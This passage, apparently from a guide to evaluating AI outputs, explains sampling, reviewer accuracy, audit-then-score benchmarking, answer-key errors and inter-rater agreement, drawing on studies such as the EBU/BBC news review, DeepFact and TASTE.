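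Risk-weighted sampling takes the same idea further by giving each item its own chance of selection. At Pinterest, software scores every post for how likely it is to break a rule. The chance of drawing a post is proportional to its number of views multiplied by its score, plus a small constant in the score so that no post has a zero chance. For the shop, where each reply has one reader, only the score would matter. If *pᵢ* is the chance of drawing reply *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 when the reviewer calls it bad and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

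Σ(*yᵢ* / *pᵢ*) / Σ(1 / *pᵢ*)

A reply with twice the usual chance of selection therefore counts half as much. The estimate can be sound even if the scores are inaccurate. Dobi and colleagues point out that less accurate scores widen the intervals, but the weighting still corrects for who was likely to be in the sample. Items that had little chance of selection are the danger, because one bad reply with a tenth of the usual chance counts as ten bad replies and can move the day's figure by itself. When a figure jumps, Pinterest sends the positives with the most influence to experts before anyone accepts the change as real.

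Pinterest's system has sampled live traffic every day for more than a year. It alerts an engineer when a weekly change exceeds a set size, so a judgement about content can trigger an alarm much as Microsoft's count of failed calls does. The comparison with an AI assistant is limited because Pinterest is judging what its users post, and a language model does the daily labelling. Pinterest first compared the model's labels with the majority vote of three human labels. It keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can check only relative figures and a simulation.

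### Why flagged replies give no overall rate

Many teams review only the outputs that users complain about or that software marks as doubtful, which is often a good use of their time. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), clinicians corrected a model's account of when patients had moved from one line of treatment to the next. When they reviewed patients in random order, they had to check 112 of the 136 on average before the remaining error fell to 5%. They had to check only 63 when software chose the patients whose records gave the most reason for doubt.

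The same property makes the flagged cases useless for estimating how often the model is wrong. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) compared ways of picking out doubtful AI translations from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. A panel of language models labelled the errors in a sample of 3,000 translations, using a human translation as an aid. The best risk score put 81.6% of the major errors in the top 10% of translations, so major errors were about eight times as common there as in the whole sample. A reviewer who read only those translations would greatly overestimate how often the AI translators made major errors.

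If the shop reads 50 replies that customers complained about and finds 35 of them wrong, most complaints are justified. The failure rate for the day could still be 0.35%, if those 35 were the only bad replies, or 20%, if most customers never noticed the errors. Reading more complaints would not narrow that range. At Pinterest, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues mention that some users do not report such content because they were looking for it, much like the people who gave a thumbs-up to flattery.

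A team can review both flagged and random outputs and get the benefits of each, as long as it treats them as two groups with different weights. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) comes close to this. Two experts checked labels that a language model had helped produce for clinical-trial documents. They reviewed the 40 items with the lowest model confidence and agreed with the model on 35. They also reviewed 24 items drawn at random from the rest and agreed on all of them. The study concludes that its labels are about as accurate as fully manual ones. But 24 reviews without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 12%, and because the random draw excluded the low-confidence items, it doesn't measure accuracy on them.

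### Cost, delay and privacy

At two minutes a reply, a sample of 400 takes the shop about 13 hours to read, which it could manage every week but perhaps not every day. Refund replies are unusually quick to check, and for more complicated outputs the time and money needed for review can determine the design. Dobi and colleagues say that human-only studies at Pinterest were infrequent because they were expensive and slow, and that labelling by a language model cut the cost more than tenfold and the delay about fifteenfold. Whether a shop can trust such labels depends on how it checks them against human ones, which a later section covers.

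Delay matters because the assistant may change while reviewers are still reading its outputs. If the shop finishes labelling a weekly sample the following Wednesday, the labels can confirm that something went wrong nine days earlier, but they come too late to replace an alarm. If engineers have released two new versions since then, the results may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

Privacy rules can shrink the population from which reviewers draw their sample. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also block sharing. Suppose 70% of the shop's customers let it read their conversations, and reviewers find that 4% of those replies fail. With no assumption about the other 30%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.8% to 32.8%. It is probably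 near 4%, but that is a guess, because customers with something embarrassing or complicated to discuss may be more likely to refuse. Removing names and order numbers may persuade more people to agree, but it may also remove the delivery date, which the reviewer needs to check the deadline.

### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes one of the largest human reviews of AI answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public broadcasters, and 22 broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about the news, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" One broadcaster worked in two languages, so the expected total was 2,760 answers. Refusals,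 technical failures and reviewer absences reduced this to 2,709, which 271 journalists reviewed along with 353 answers to optional local questions.

The organisers hid the assistants' names. Journalists rated each answer on accuracy (including the accuracy of direct quotes), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialising, which meant adding a point of view that the cited source did not contain. For each criterion a journalist could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Journalists also had written instructions to judge an answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so that later news would not count against it.

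Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and some issue in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Opinion presented as fact and editorialising each affected 6%. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and one of them, Copilot, did so in an answer that also gave the date he died.

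| Assistant | Answers | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% | 13% |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% | 10% |

The headline figure weights the four assistants equally, although people don't use them equally. Without Gemini, it would be about 34%. If ChatGPT handled 80% of readers' questions and the other three shared the rest equally, the same labels would give 38%.

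The study's questions are also not a random sample of what people ask. The organisers began with common search queries and kept those on which the most broadcasters had published something. Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few readers would include. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the block for the study. The request may have greatly affected Gemini, which often wrote "according to" a broadcaster without linking to anything by it. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have been responding to the wording of the request. Its 72% for sourcing could therefore be much lower in ordinary use, though the study has no answers without the request for comparison.

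The 2,709 answers share 30 questions, and some questions were much harder than others. For example, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. When answers come in groups of size *m* with a correlation of *ρ* within each group, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With about 90 answers per question, even a modest correlation of 0.1 would make the 2,709 answers equivalent to about 270 independent ones. The margin of error on the 45% figure would then be 6 points, compared with under 2 if all the answers were independent, and even the 6-point margin assumes that the questions were a random sample.

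Project teams rechecked every significant issue that a journalist had reported to see whether the evidence supported it. The study describes no similar search for problems in answers that journalists had passed, so the checks probably removed more false alarms than they caught missed faults. On the other hand, the broadcasters had an interest in finding faults, even with the assistants' names hidden, because they were judging companies with which they are in dispute over the use of their journalism, and the 45% figure supports their case.

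The BBC's share of the new data can be roughly compared with a smaller study it ran on answers from December 2024. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% (of 362) to 37% (of 237). If the answers are treated as independent, this 14-point drop has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the questions had also changed. The organisers had to choose them further in advance, which left out many fast-moving stories of the kind that assistants get wrong. The second round also used only free versions of the assistants, whereas the first had used some paid ones, and this should if anything have made the results worse. The assistants probably improved, but the differences between the rounds make it unclear by how much.

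The journalists' feedback suggests that checking a single answer could take several hours. At two hours each, the 2,709 answers would have taken one person about three years of full-time work. By the time the results appeared in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The EBU (2025) said then that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but a second international round does not seem to have followed quickly. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October figures. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is part of a new British series of reports on chatbots, but the series uses a separate benchmark and will not show whether the 45% has changed.

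The share of answers with a significant issue also varied widely between broadcasters, from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets of reviews. Each set had about 120 answers, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance does not explain most of that range. The assistants may be worse in some languages, or have less material to draw on from some broadcasters. Some newsrooms may also have been stricter than others, despite the shared instructions and examples. Each newsroom rated only its own set of answers, so the study cannot separate differences in answer quality from differences in strictness.

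## How accurate expert reviewers are

The EBU and BBC could not tell whether low ratings came from strict newsrooms or poor answers, because nobody had an independent verdict on the answers. Such a verdict is possible when the question is factual, even if the fact takes hours to establish. An organiser who knows the correct label for some items can hide them among the others and count how often each reviewer labels them correctly.

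### Known-answer items

The shop could take a correct reply, change "14 June" to "24 June" and slip it into a reviewer's batch. Planting an error takes a minute, so this is a faster way to get items whose labels are certain than finding an existing error, which may take an afternoon. Reviewers must not be able to tell which replies were altered. The batch also needs replies that the shop knows to be good, or a reviewer who failed everything would get full marks.

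The shop should count the two kinds of mistake separately. Suppose its reviewers catch 80% of the bad replies and wrongly fail 5% of the good ones. If 5% of real replies are bad, the reviewers will fail 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 5% = 8.75% of them. If *r* is the share of replies that reviewers fail, *c* the share of bad replies they catch and *f* the share of good ones they wrongly fail, the true failure rate is

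(*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

which brings 8.75% back to 5%. These reviewers are right about 94% of the time, but someone who passed every reply without reading it would be right 95% of the time. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the mix of good and bad items is also known.

Known-answer items measure reviewers' accuracy only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. They also don't work for qualities such as tone, where more than one rating may be reasonable.

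Many organisers instead have two reviewers label the same items and count how often they agree. When the reviewers disagree on a yes-or-no question of fact, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of items, their average accuracy can't be above 90%. But they can also agree and both be wrong, for example because they rely on the same outdated policy. Software has the same problem. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which AI systems apply written policies, traces some errors to a fault shared by the process that produced the reference answers and the process that checked them.

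### Experts checking research reports

Deep research systems are AI tools that search the web and write long reports with citations. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a hard claim can take hours to check because the literature as a whole may contradict the cited source. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used items with known answers to measure how well experts check such claims.

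The experts were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author. Professors in a pilot had often been less attuned to fine detail. The researchers don't say how many experts there were, but the test set has 15 reports and each expert checked three, which implies five. Each expert wrote six research questions about their own specialty. Three deep research systems produced reports on them, and the expert chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, one from each system.

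The researchers sampled 40 claims per report, favouring those that mattered most to the argument and those that an automatic checker flagged as doubtful. About a quarter of the items in each batch had known answers. The experts knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay.

To make false claims, the researchers altered real sentences from the reports, imitating errors that deep research systems had made in the pilot. In one sentence, they swapped the names of two studies, so each was credited with the other's finding. In another, they changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes from about one per 1,000 soil bacteria to one per 300. A third sentence listed persistence as one of several factors in how well language learners understood speech, and they changed it to the primary factor. For true claims, the researchers picked narrow statements with a citation, such as a single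 statistic, and confirmed them against the source. When the experts later saw the answer key, they agreed with 99.3% of it, so mistakes in the key can't explain many of their errors.

Working alone, the experts labelled only 60.8% of the known-answer items correctly, though they reported high confidence. A second reviewer might not have exposed these errors, because in the pilot, second reviewers from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

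### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues then gave the experts a different job, in a procedure called audit-then-score. Suppose an expert has marked the altered sentence about soil bacteria as supported. A verifier, an AI program that checks claims, looks up the source and labels the sentence contradictory. Ordinary scoring would count this as the verifier's mistake. In audit-then-score, the verifier submits its evidence that the source gives about one gene per 1,000 cells. An auditor, in this case the same expert, compares that evidence with the reasons for the existing label and finds it stronger. The label is changed, which creates a new version of the benchmark (the whole set of labelled claims). The verifier is scored only after this change, so its answer counts as correct. If the auditor had rejected the evidence, the label would have stayed the same and the verifier's answer would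 have counted as wrong.

The experts completed one unassisted round and three audits, each audit with a stronger verifier than the last. SmolAgents is an existing tool, and the team built DeepFact-Eval.

| Round | Verifier | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on known-answer items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
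| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Auditing every dispute may be unnecessary. In a simulation, accuracy still reached 89.5% when a random three quarters of disputes were audited, but fell to 76.2% when only a quarter were.

Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, by members of the team, attributes the improvement to the difference between the two jobs. An expert working from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two finished cases.

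The results of the first audit fit this explanation. The experts had mislabelled 56 of the 143 known-answer items. The verifier, SmolAgents, answered 40 of these correctly, and the experts adopted its answer on 32. It was wrong on 23 items that the experts had labelled correctly, and the experts kept their own labels on 19 of those. Experts and verifier together were more accurate than the experts alone or the verifier alone, which was correct on about 73% of items. But the 16 items that both had got wrong all stayed wrong. The procedure reopens a label only when a verifier disputes it, so, like agreement between two people, it can miss errors that both make.

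### What the accuracy figures mean

Of the 143 known-answer items, 120 were false and 23 were true. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%, well above the unassisted experts and slightly above the same experts after their first audit.

That comparison depends on how the researchers counted the experts' labels. Experts could label a claim "supported", "inconclusive" or "contradictory". Huang and colleagues say that they merged the last two into "unsupported" when scoring verifiers, but they don't say whether they did the same for the experts. If they didn't, an expert who labeled a false claim "inconclusive" when the key had "contradictory" was marked wrong despite noticing a problem.

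If the labels were merged, the unassisted experts' 87 correct answers included between 64 and 87 of the 120 false claims, depending on how many of the 23 true ones they recognised. They would therefore have missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors (28% to 47%), a poor result for specialists who had chosen the reports themselves.

The experts' error rate on ordinary claims may differ from the 39% measured on the known-answer items. Leaving out the planted errors, only 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. On claims in that proportion, experts who recognised every true claim and caught 53% of the false ones would be right about 87% of the time. Experts who recognised only half of the true claims would be right little more than half the time. Both groups could have scored 60.8% on the known-answer items, so separate figures for true and false claims are needed to distinguish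 them.

The final 90.9% has the same ambiguity. By then the experts must have caught at least 107 of the false claims, up from at most 87. But they may have recognised anywhere from 10 to all 23 of the true claims. Experts who had simply grown more suspicious over the four rounds would also have scored well, because most of the claims were false.

### Where the improvement came from

The audits changed several things at once. The experts judged disputes instead of labelling from scratch, received evidence that an AI system had gathered, and returned to claims they had seen before. From the second audit on, they also had to explain any label change in writing. No comparison group rechecked the same claims without AI help, so the study can't show how much of the 30-point gain came from auditing itself.

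Some of the errors in the first round may also reflect how long people were willing to search. The project took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, including some that the team labelled itself, or roughly 25 minutes per claim over all the rounds. A hard claim can take hours.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that much of the gain in accuracy came from the evidence. The researchers had AI verifiers audit one another with no human involved. In every pairing, the result was more accurate than the audited verifier was alone, and weak verifiers auditing strong ones did about as well as strong ones auditing weak ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that auditing is limited by the available evidence rather than by the auditor's skill. If so, experts who had the verifier's evidence from the start might have done just as well without a separate audit.

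The overall rise is less likely to be due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 15 reports, the 95% interval for even the last audit's gain was 1.4 to 7.9 points, entirely above zero. However, resampling reports does not show how much the results would change with different people, and the study probably included only five.

### Verifiers that help set the standard

DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report, searches for relevant documents and generates follow-up questions about each before giving a verdict with reasons. It matched the final labels on 83.4% of the 621 test claims with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The best other deep research tool scored 69.1% and the best traditional fact-checker 58.5%. Roughly 60% of the test claims were supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have done about as well as the best traditional checker. DeepFact-Eval with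 GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%.

DeepFact-Eval had also helped set these labels. It was the verifier in the second and third audits, and whenever the experts accepted one of its objections, they changed the label to match its verdict. Of the tools it was compared with, only SmolAgents had a similar chance to influence the labels. An expert approved each change, but the comparison still favours DeepFact-Eval to an unknown extent.

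Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can "subtly tune the benchmark" to the habits of the verifiers and auditors. This matters more because they plan to leave most future audits to AI, with experts checking periodically. Their safeguards include measuring accuracy on hidden known-answer items, whose labels the researchers fixed in advance, and running a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. The maintainers will also publish a log of changes, and anyone who reports a score should name the benchmark version. Researchers comparing an old verifier with a new one must score both on the same version.

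The known-answer items would reveal a general decline in label quality, but they would be less likely to reveal a bias on claims unlike the planted ones, such as a preference for sources that DeepFact-Eval finds easily. The experts in this study have seen the answer key, so testing them again would require new items.

A fairer test uses labels that DeepFact-Eval did not help set. It matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, but only 55% in a sample from ExpertQA, in which people had rated sentences from AI answers to experts' questions. Experts then re-examined some of the disagreements without knowing the source of each label. On ExpertQA, they agreed with DeepFact-Eval in 28 of 30 disagreements, even though the original reviewers had called each sentence "definitely" correct or incorrect. On SciFact, the evidence supplied with the claim did not support the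 original label in 12 of 29 disagreements. Experts could resolve 10 of the other 17, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval in 4 of those 10.

The researchers estimate from these results that DeepFact-Eval's true accuracy on SciFact is 94.7%. But they re-examined only the cases where it and the dataset disagreed. This could raise the estimate but not lower it, because any claim that both got wrong still counted as correct.

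### Errors in other answer keys

Experts also make mistakes when they write the questions themselves. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions. They came from nearly 1,000 subject experts, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had other experts check each question and answer, with help from AI models. They approved 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689.

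Those figures include items revised to fix an ambiguous question or faulty notation, and items left unsettled because the team lacked the right specialist, so they don't show that three quarters of the answers were wrong. Still, the revisions raised the accuracy of eight AI models by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points. The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops AI models, and they used models' attempts at the questions as part of the evidence, which may have biased the new key towards answers that models tend to give.

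Epoch AI had a similar experience with FrontierMath, its set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians had written and vetted. According to a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42%.

Several of these audits began with AI models disagreeing with the answer key, but how often the key was wrong in such cases varied greatly. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study that ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. The key was wrong for 63 of the 69 disputed questions, and the models' shared answer was right for 61. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, at least half of the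 models chose the same answer against the key on 1,140 questions. A search-based AI checker examined 998 of these and found a wrong label in only 23.8%. Models, like people, can share a mistake, so their agreement against a label is a good reason to re-examine it but not to change it without checking.

Auditors' own accuracy also needs checking. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) compared the labels in a test of medical calculations with physicians' own results for 50 cases flagged for review. The original labels differed from the physicians' results by 72.7% on average, and the recomputed labels by 20.1%. The comparison assumes the physicians were correct, which a few items with known answers would have helped test.

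Error rates are much lower when a reviewer can find the answer in one place. In *ListQA* (2026), a second person validated every question and answer, and a later audit against the source tables in Wikipedia found errors in 8 of 481. For *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), two financial experts checked a sample of automatically derived labels against accounting definitions. They corrected 1.3% of the numbers in one task and 2.1% of the facts in another, which changed models' scores on the checked items by at most 1.4 points. The shop's refund deadlines depend on an order record and a short policy, so checking them is probably closer to these cases than to checking a research report. The shop's reviewers may do much better than the PhD students did, and testing them on a few dozen altered replies would give a first estimate of their accuracy.

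## When competent reviewers disagree

The shop can mark its reviewers right or wrong on an altered deadline because it knows the correct one, but it has no known answer for whether a reply was patient enough with an irritated customer. When one reviewer passes such a reply and another fails it, the shop needs to know why they disagree before it can decide what to count as ground truth.

### Where disagreement comes from

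Suppose the customer with the final-sale boots complains that they hurt, and the assistant answers, "We don't take back final-sale items." Reviewer A fails this as curt and reviewer B passes it as clear. B may have skimmed the conversation and missed how upset the customer was. Or the reviewers may have been told only that replies should be "polite", which A takes to require an apology and B doesn't. Or both may have read carefully and understood the instructions the same way, but disagree about how warm a shop should be. More careful reading would prevent the first kind of disagreement and clearer instructions would prevent the second, but neither would resolve the third.

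The shop can measure carelessness by mixing some replies back into the same reviewer's batch a few weeks later. Suppose A and B each contradict themselves on 4% of replies but disagree with each other on 20%. Carelessness then explains little of their disagreement, because two reviewers with identical views who were that inconsistent would disagree on only about 4%. The shop can test the instructions by rewriting them and giving them to new reviewers with a similar batch. If the disagreement about apologies disappears, the original wording probably caused it. If disagreement remains after both tests, and each reviewer gives the same reasons every time, it is likely to be a real difference of judgement.

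*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives an unusually detailed breakdown of why experts disagree. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals for research projects, then met in pairs to discuss their differences. A language model summarised the transcripts and sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 5% it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question behind it. These disagreements, 37% of the total, look fixable. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In a further 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Experiments could in principle settle these, so they are closer to questions whose answers aren't known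 yet than to matters of taste. The remaining 19% had other causes. The percentages are rough, since the model also devised the categories and gave each disagreement only one cause.

In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), two experts independently graded six AI models' answers to each of 413 business problems. Each expert ranked the answers, scored them on general qualities such as reasoning, and marked them against a checklist written by the problem's author. The researchers compared the resulting orders using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.77 between an expert's ranking and the order implied by the same expert's scores, but only 0.34 between two experts' rankings. Ignoring ties, the orders agreed on about 88% of pairs in the first comparison and 67% in the second.

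Random mistakes in filling in the forms would have lowered both figures, so these mistakes can't explain the whole gap. Misreading could explain more of it, because an expert who misunderstood an answer would carry the mistake into both the ranking and the scores. Vague criteria seem to explain some of it too, but not all, since agreement between experts rose only to 0.43 on the checklists, which were much more specific.

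### Agreement beyond chance

Teams often summarise disagreement in a single number, and the simplest is the percentage of outputs that get the same label from both reviewers. Suppose A and B label the same 100 replies:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 70 | 12 |
| **A fails** | 8 | 10 |

They agree on 80. But both pass most replies, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. A passes 82% and B passes 78%, which gives a chance agreement of 0.82 × 0.78 + 0.18 × 0.22, or about 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance,

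κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows why the kappa of 0.38 is so far below the 80% agreement rate. Of the 30 replies that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only 10.

Kappa also depends on the share of outputs that are bad. Take two reviewers like those in the previous section, who each catch 80% of bad replies and wrongly fail 5% of good ones, and assume their mistakes are independent. In a batch where half the replies are bad, they agree on 79% and kappa is 0.58. In a batch where 5% are bad, they agree on 89%, but kappa is only 0.33. Kappa falls even though their skill is the same, because chance agreement rises from 51% to 84% and more than half of the replies that each reviewer fails are good ones, which the other will usually pass.

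A low kappa for a good assistant is therefore weak evidence of poor reviewers, and rules of thumb that call a given kappa "fair" or "good" regardless of the mix of outputs can mislead. But a low kappa does mean that the shop can't rely on one reviewer's verdict to identify individual failures it wants to act on. Publishing all four counts would let readers see both points.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two reviewers, missing labels and graded scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if someone randomly shuffled all the labels among the replies. The analyst chooses how heavily to count each kind of disagreement. With squared differences on a five-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. For the 100 replies above, alpha is also about 0.38, and it too drops when failures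 are rare.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

Neither coefficient can distinguish a reviewer who is sure the reply was curt from one who found both ratings reasonable but had to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call it "rating indeterminacy" when a reviewer can find several ratings of the same output reasonable. Most rating tasks make the reviewer choose only one. The paper instead lets reviewers mark every rating they consider reasonable, and it calls these ratings a response set.

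An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out a model that links the two. Each reviewer has a stable set of ratings that they would accept after careful reading. A lapse of attention can make the set they report differ from the stable one. If the task then demands a single rating, the reviewer picks one from the reported set. In symbols,

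*O* = *F*(*E θ*\*)

where *θ*\* lists the share of reviewers holding each stable set, *E* contains the probabilities of each kind of lapse, *F* contains the probabilities of choosing each rating from a given set, and *O* is the resulting share of forced choices. The model assumes that *E* and *F* are the same for all reviewers, which is a simplification, since some people are more careless than others.

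Forced choices show only *O*, and very different views can produce the same *O*. Suppose the shop asks its staff and a group of customers whether the reply about the boots was patient, and nobody answers by mistake. People who find both ratings reasonable choose "patient" 60% of the time.

| Group | Accept only "patient" | Accept only "not patient" | Accept both | Forced choice of "patient" | Accept "not patient" at all |
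|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Customers | 30% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

The customers' 60% is made up of the 30% who accept only "patient" and three fifths of the 50% who accept both. From the forced choices, the shop would conclude that staff and customers see the reply the same way. But if it had a rule to rewrite any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call impatient, it would rewrite this one based on the customers' ratings but not the staff's. Collecting more forced choices would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not reveal this difference.

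This matters when choosing a model grader, a language model that labels outputs in place of people. Suppose 60 of 100 replies are clearly patient, 10 are clearly impatient, and 30 could go either way. When human reviewers must choose, they pass all 30 borderline replies as patient. Grader X passes the same 30 and the 60 patient replies, but it also passes 6 of the 10 impatient ones. Grader Y gets all 70 clear cases right but fails 20 of the borderline replies. X matches the human choices on 94 replies and Y on 80, so the shop would pick X, even though X gave 6 verdicts that no reviewer would defend and Y gave none.

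Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this happens on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Graders chosen by agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than graders chosen with response sets. The gap may be much smaller for a typical team. But Guerdan and colleagues trace the problem to people and language models resolving borderline cases differently, and a team that has collected only forced choices can't tell whether that is happening.

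Response sets have drawbacks. A yes-or-no question needs only one more option, "both are reasonable", but a five-point scale has 31 possible sets. A tired reviewer can also mark everything as reasonable. Known-answer items would help detect this, because a reviewer who marks a plainly abusive reply as "arguably patient" isn't paying attention. The shop should also keep "both are reasonable" separate from "can't tell", because a reviewer who can't see the order record has a different problem from one who has all the information and finds the case borderline.

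### TASTE and its human baseline

In the TASTE benchmark (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), models predict which of two research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Much AI safety research is about risks from systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can check the answer in the usual way. Baig and colleagues therefore chose agreement with people as their measure.

The model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals was eligible for the benchmark if one researcher felt strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. A limit on how often each proposal could appear left 92 pairs.

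The filters were meant to select clear cases, but each label is still one person's opinion. According to Baig and colleagues, three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38. A high score therefore partly reflects success at predicting what those three people like.

The best of 19 models, Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team randomly picked a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller, and checked which proposal scored higher. Excluding ties, agreement with the labels was 77% on 85 pairs, but it could have ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the limit on repeated proposals removed. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

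Even the top model's 60% may be due in large part to luck. With 92 pairs, about 95% of coin-flippers would score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 coin-flippers would average almost exactly 60%. The models as a group averaged 52%. In Fable 5's favour, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and a similar rise appeared when it scored proposals one at a time.

The gap between models and people is harder to attribute to chance, and disagreement among the researchers doesn't explain it. Fable 5 scored only 64% on the 63 pairs where the outside researchers' verdict matched the label. Some of the gap comes from models applying the wrong standard. The researchers and the models were both told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by that anyway. On pairs written for the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% with the question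 visible and 47% without it. Hiding the question raised the average score of five models by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 51% and 48% on this task, even though Baig and colleagues place them at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. The 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to think. Researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. If the objection is right, the 77% figure measures agreement between researchers' quick impressions, and their considered opinions might agree more or less.

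### Why the human figure is not a ceiling

A model can beat the 77% expected of one more researcher without any insight that the researchers lack. Suppose 80% of researchers prefer proposal X to proposal Y. Two researchers drawn at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always picks X agrees with 80% of them. If researchers split in the same proportion on every pair in a benchmark and agreed with each other 77% of the time, a model could reach 87% by always choosing the proposal that most of them prefer. The highest achievable score on TASTE may differ, because its labels come only from confident researchers.

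*TasteBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict which of two plant-based products a tasting panel will prefer. On 935 pairs, a language model combined with a statistical model was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the median panellist. The lead is narrow, since the combined model's 95% interval starts at 65.4%. But a model can do better than a single taster because individual tasters have quirks that a prediction of the average taste leaves out.

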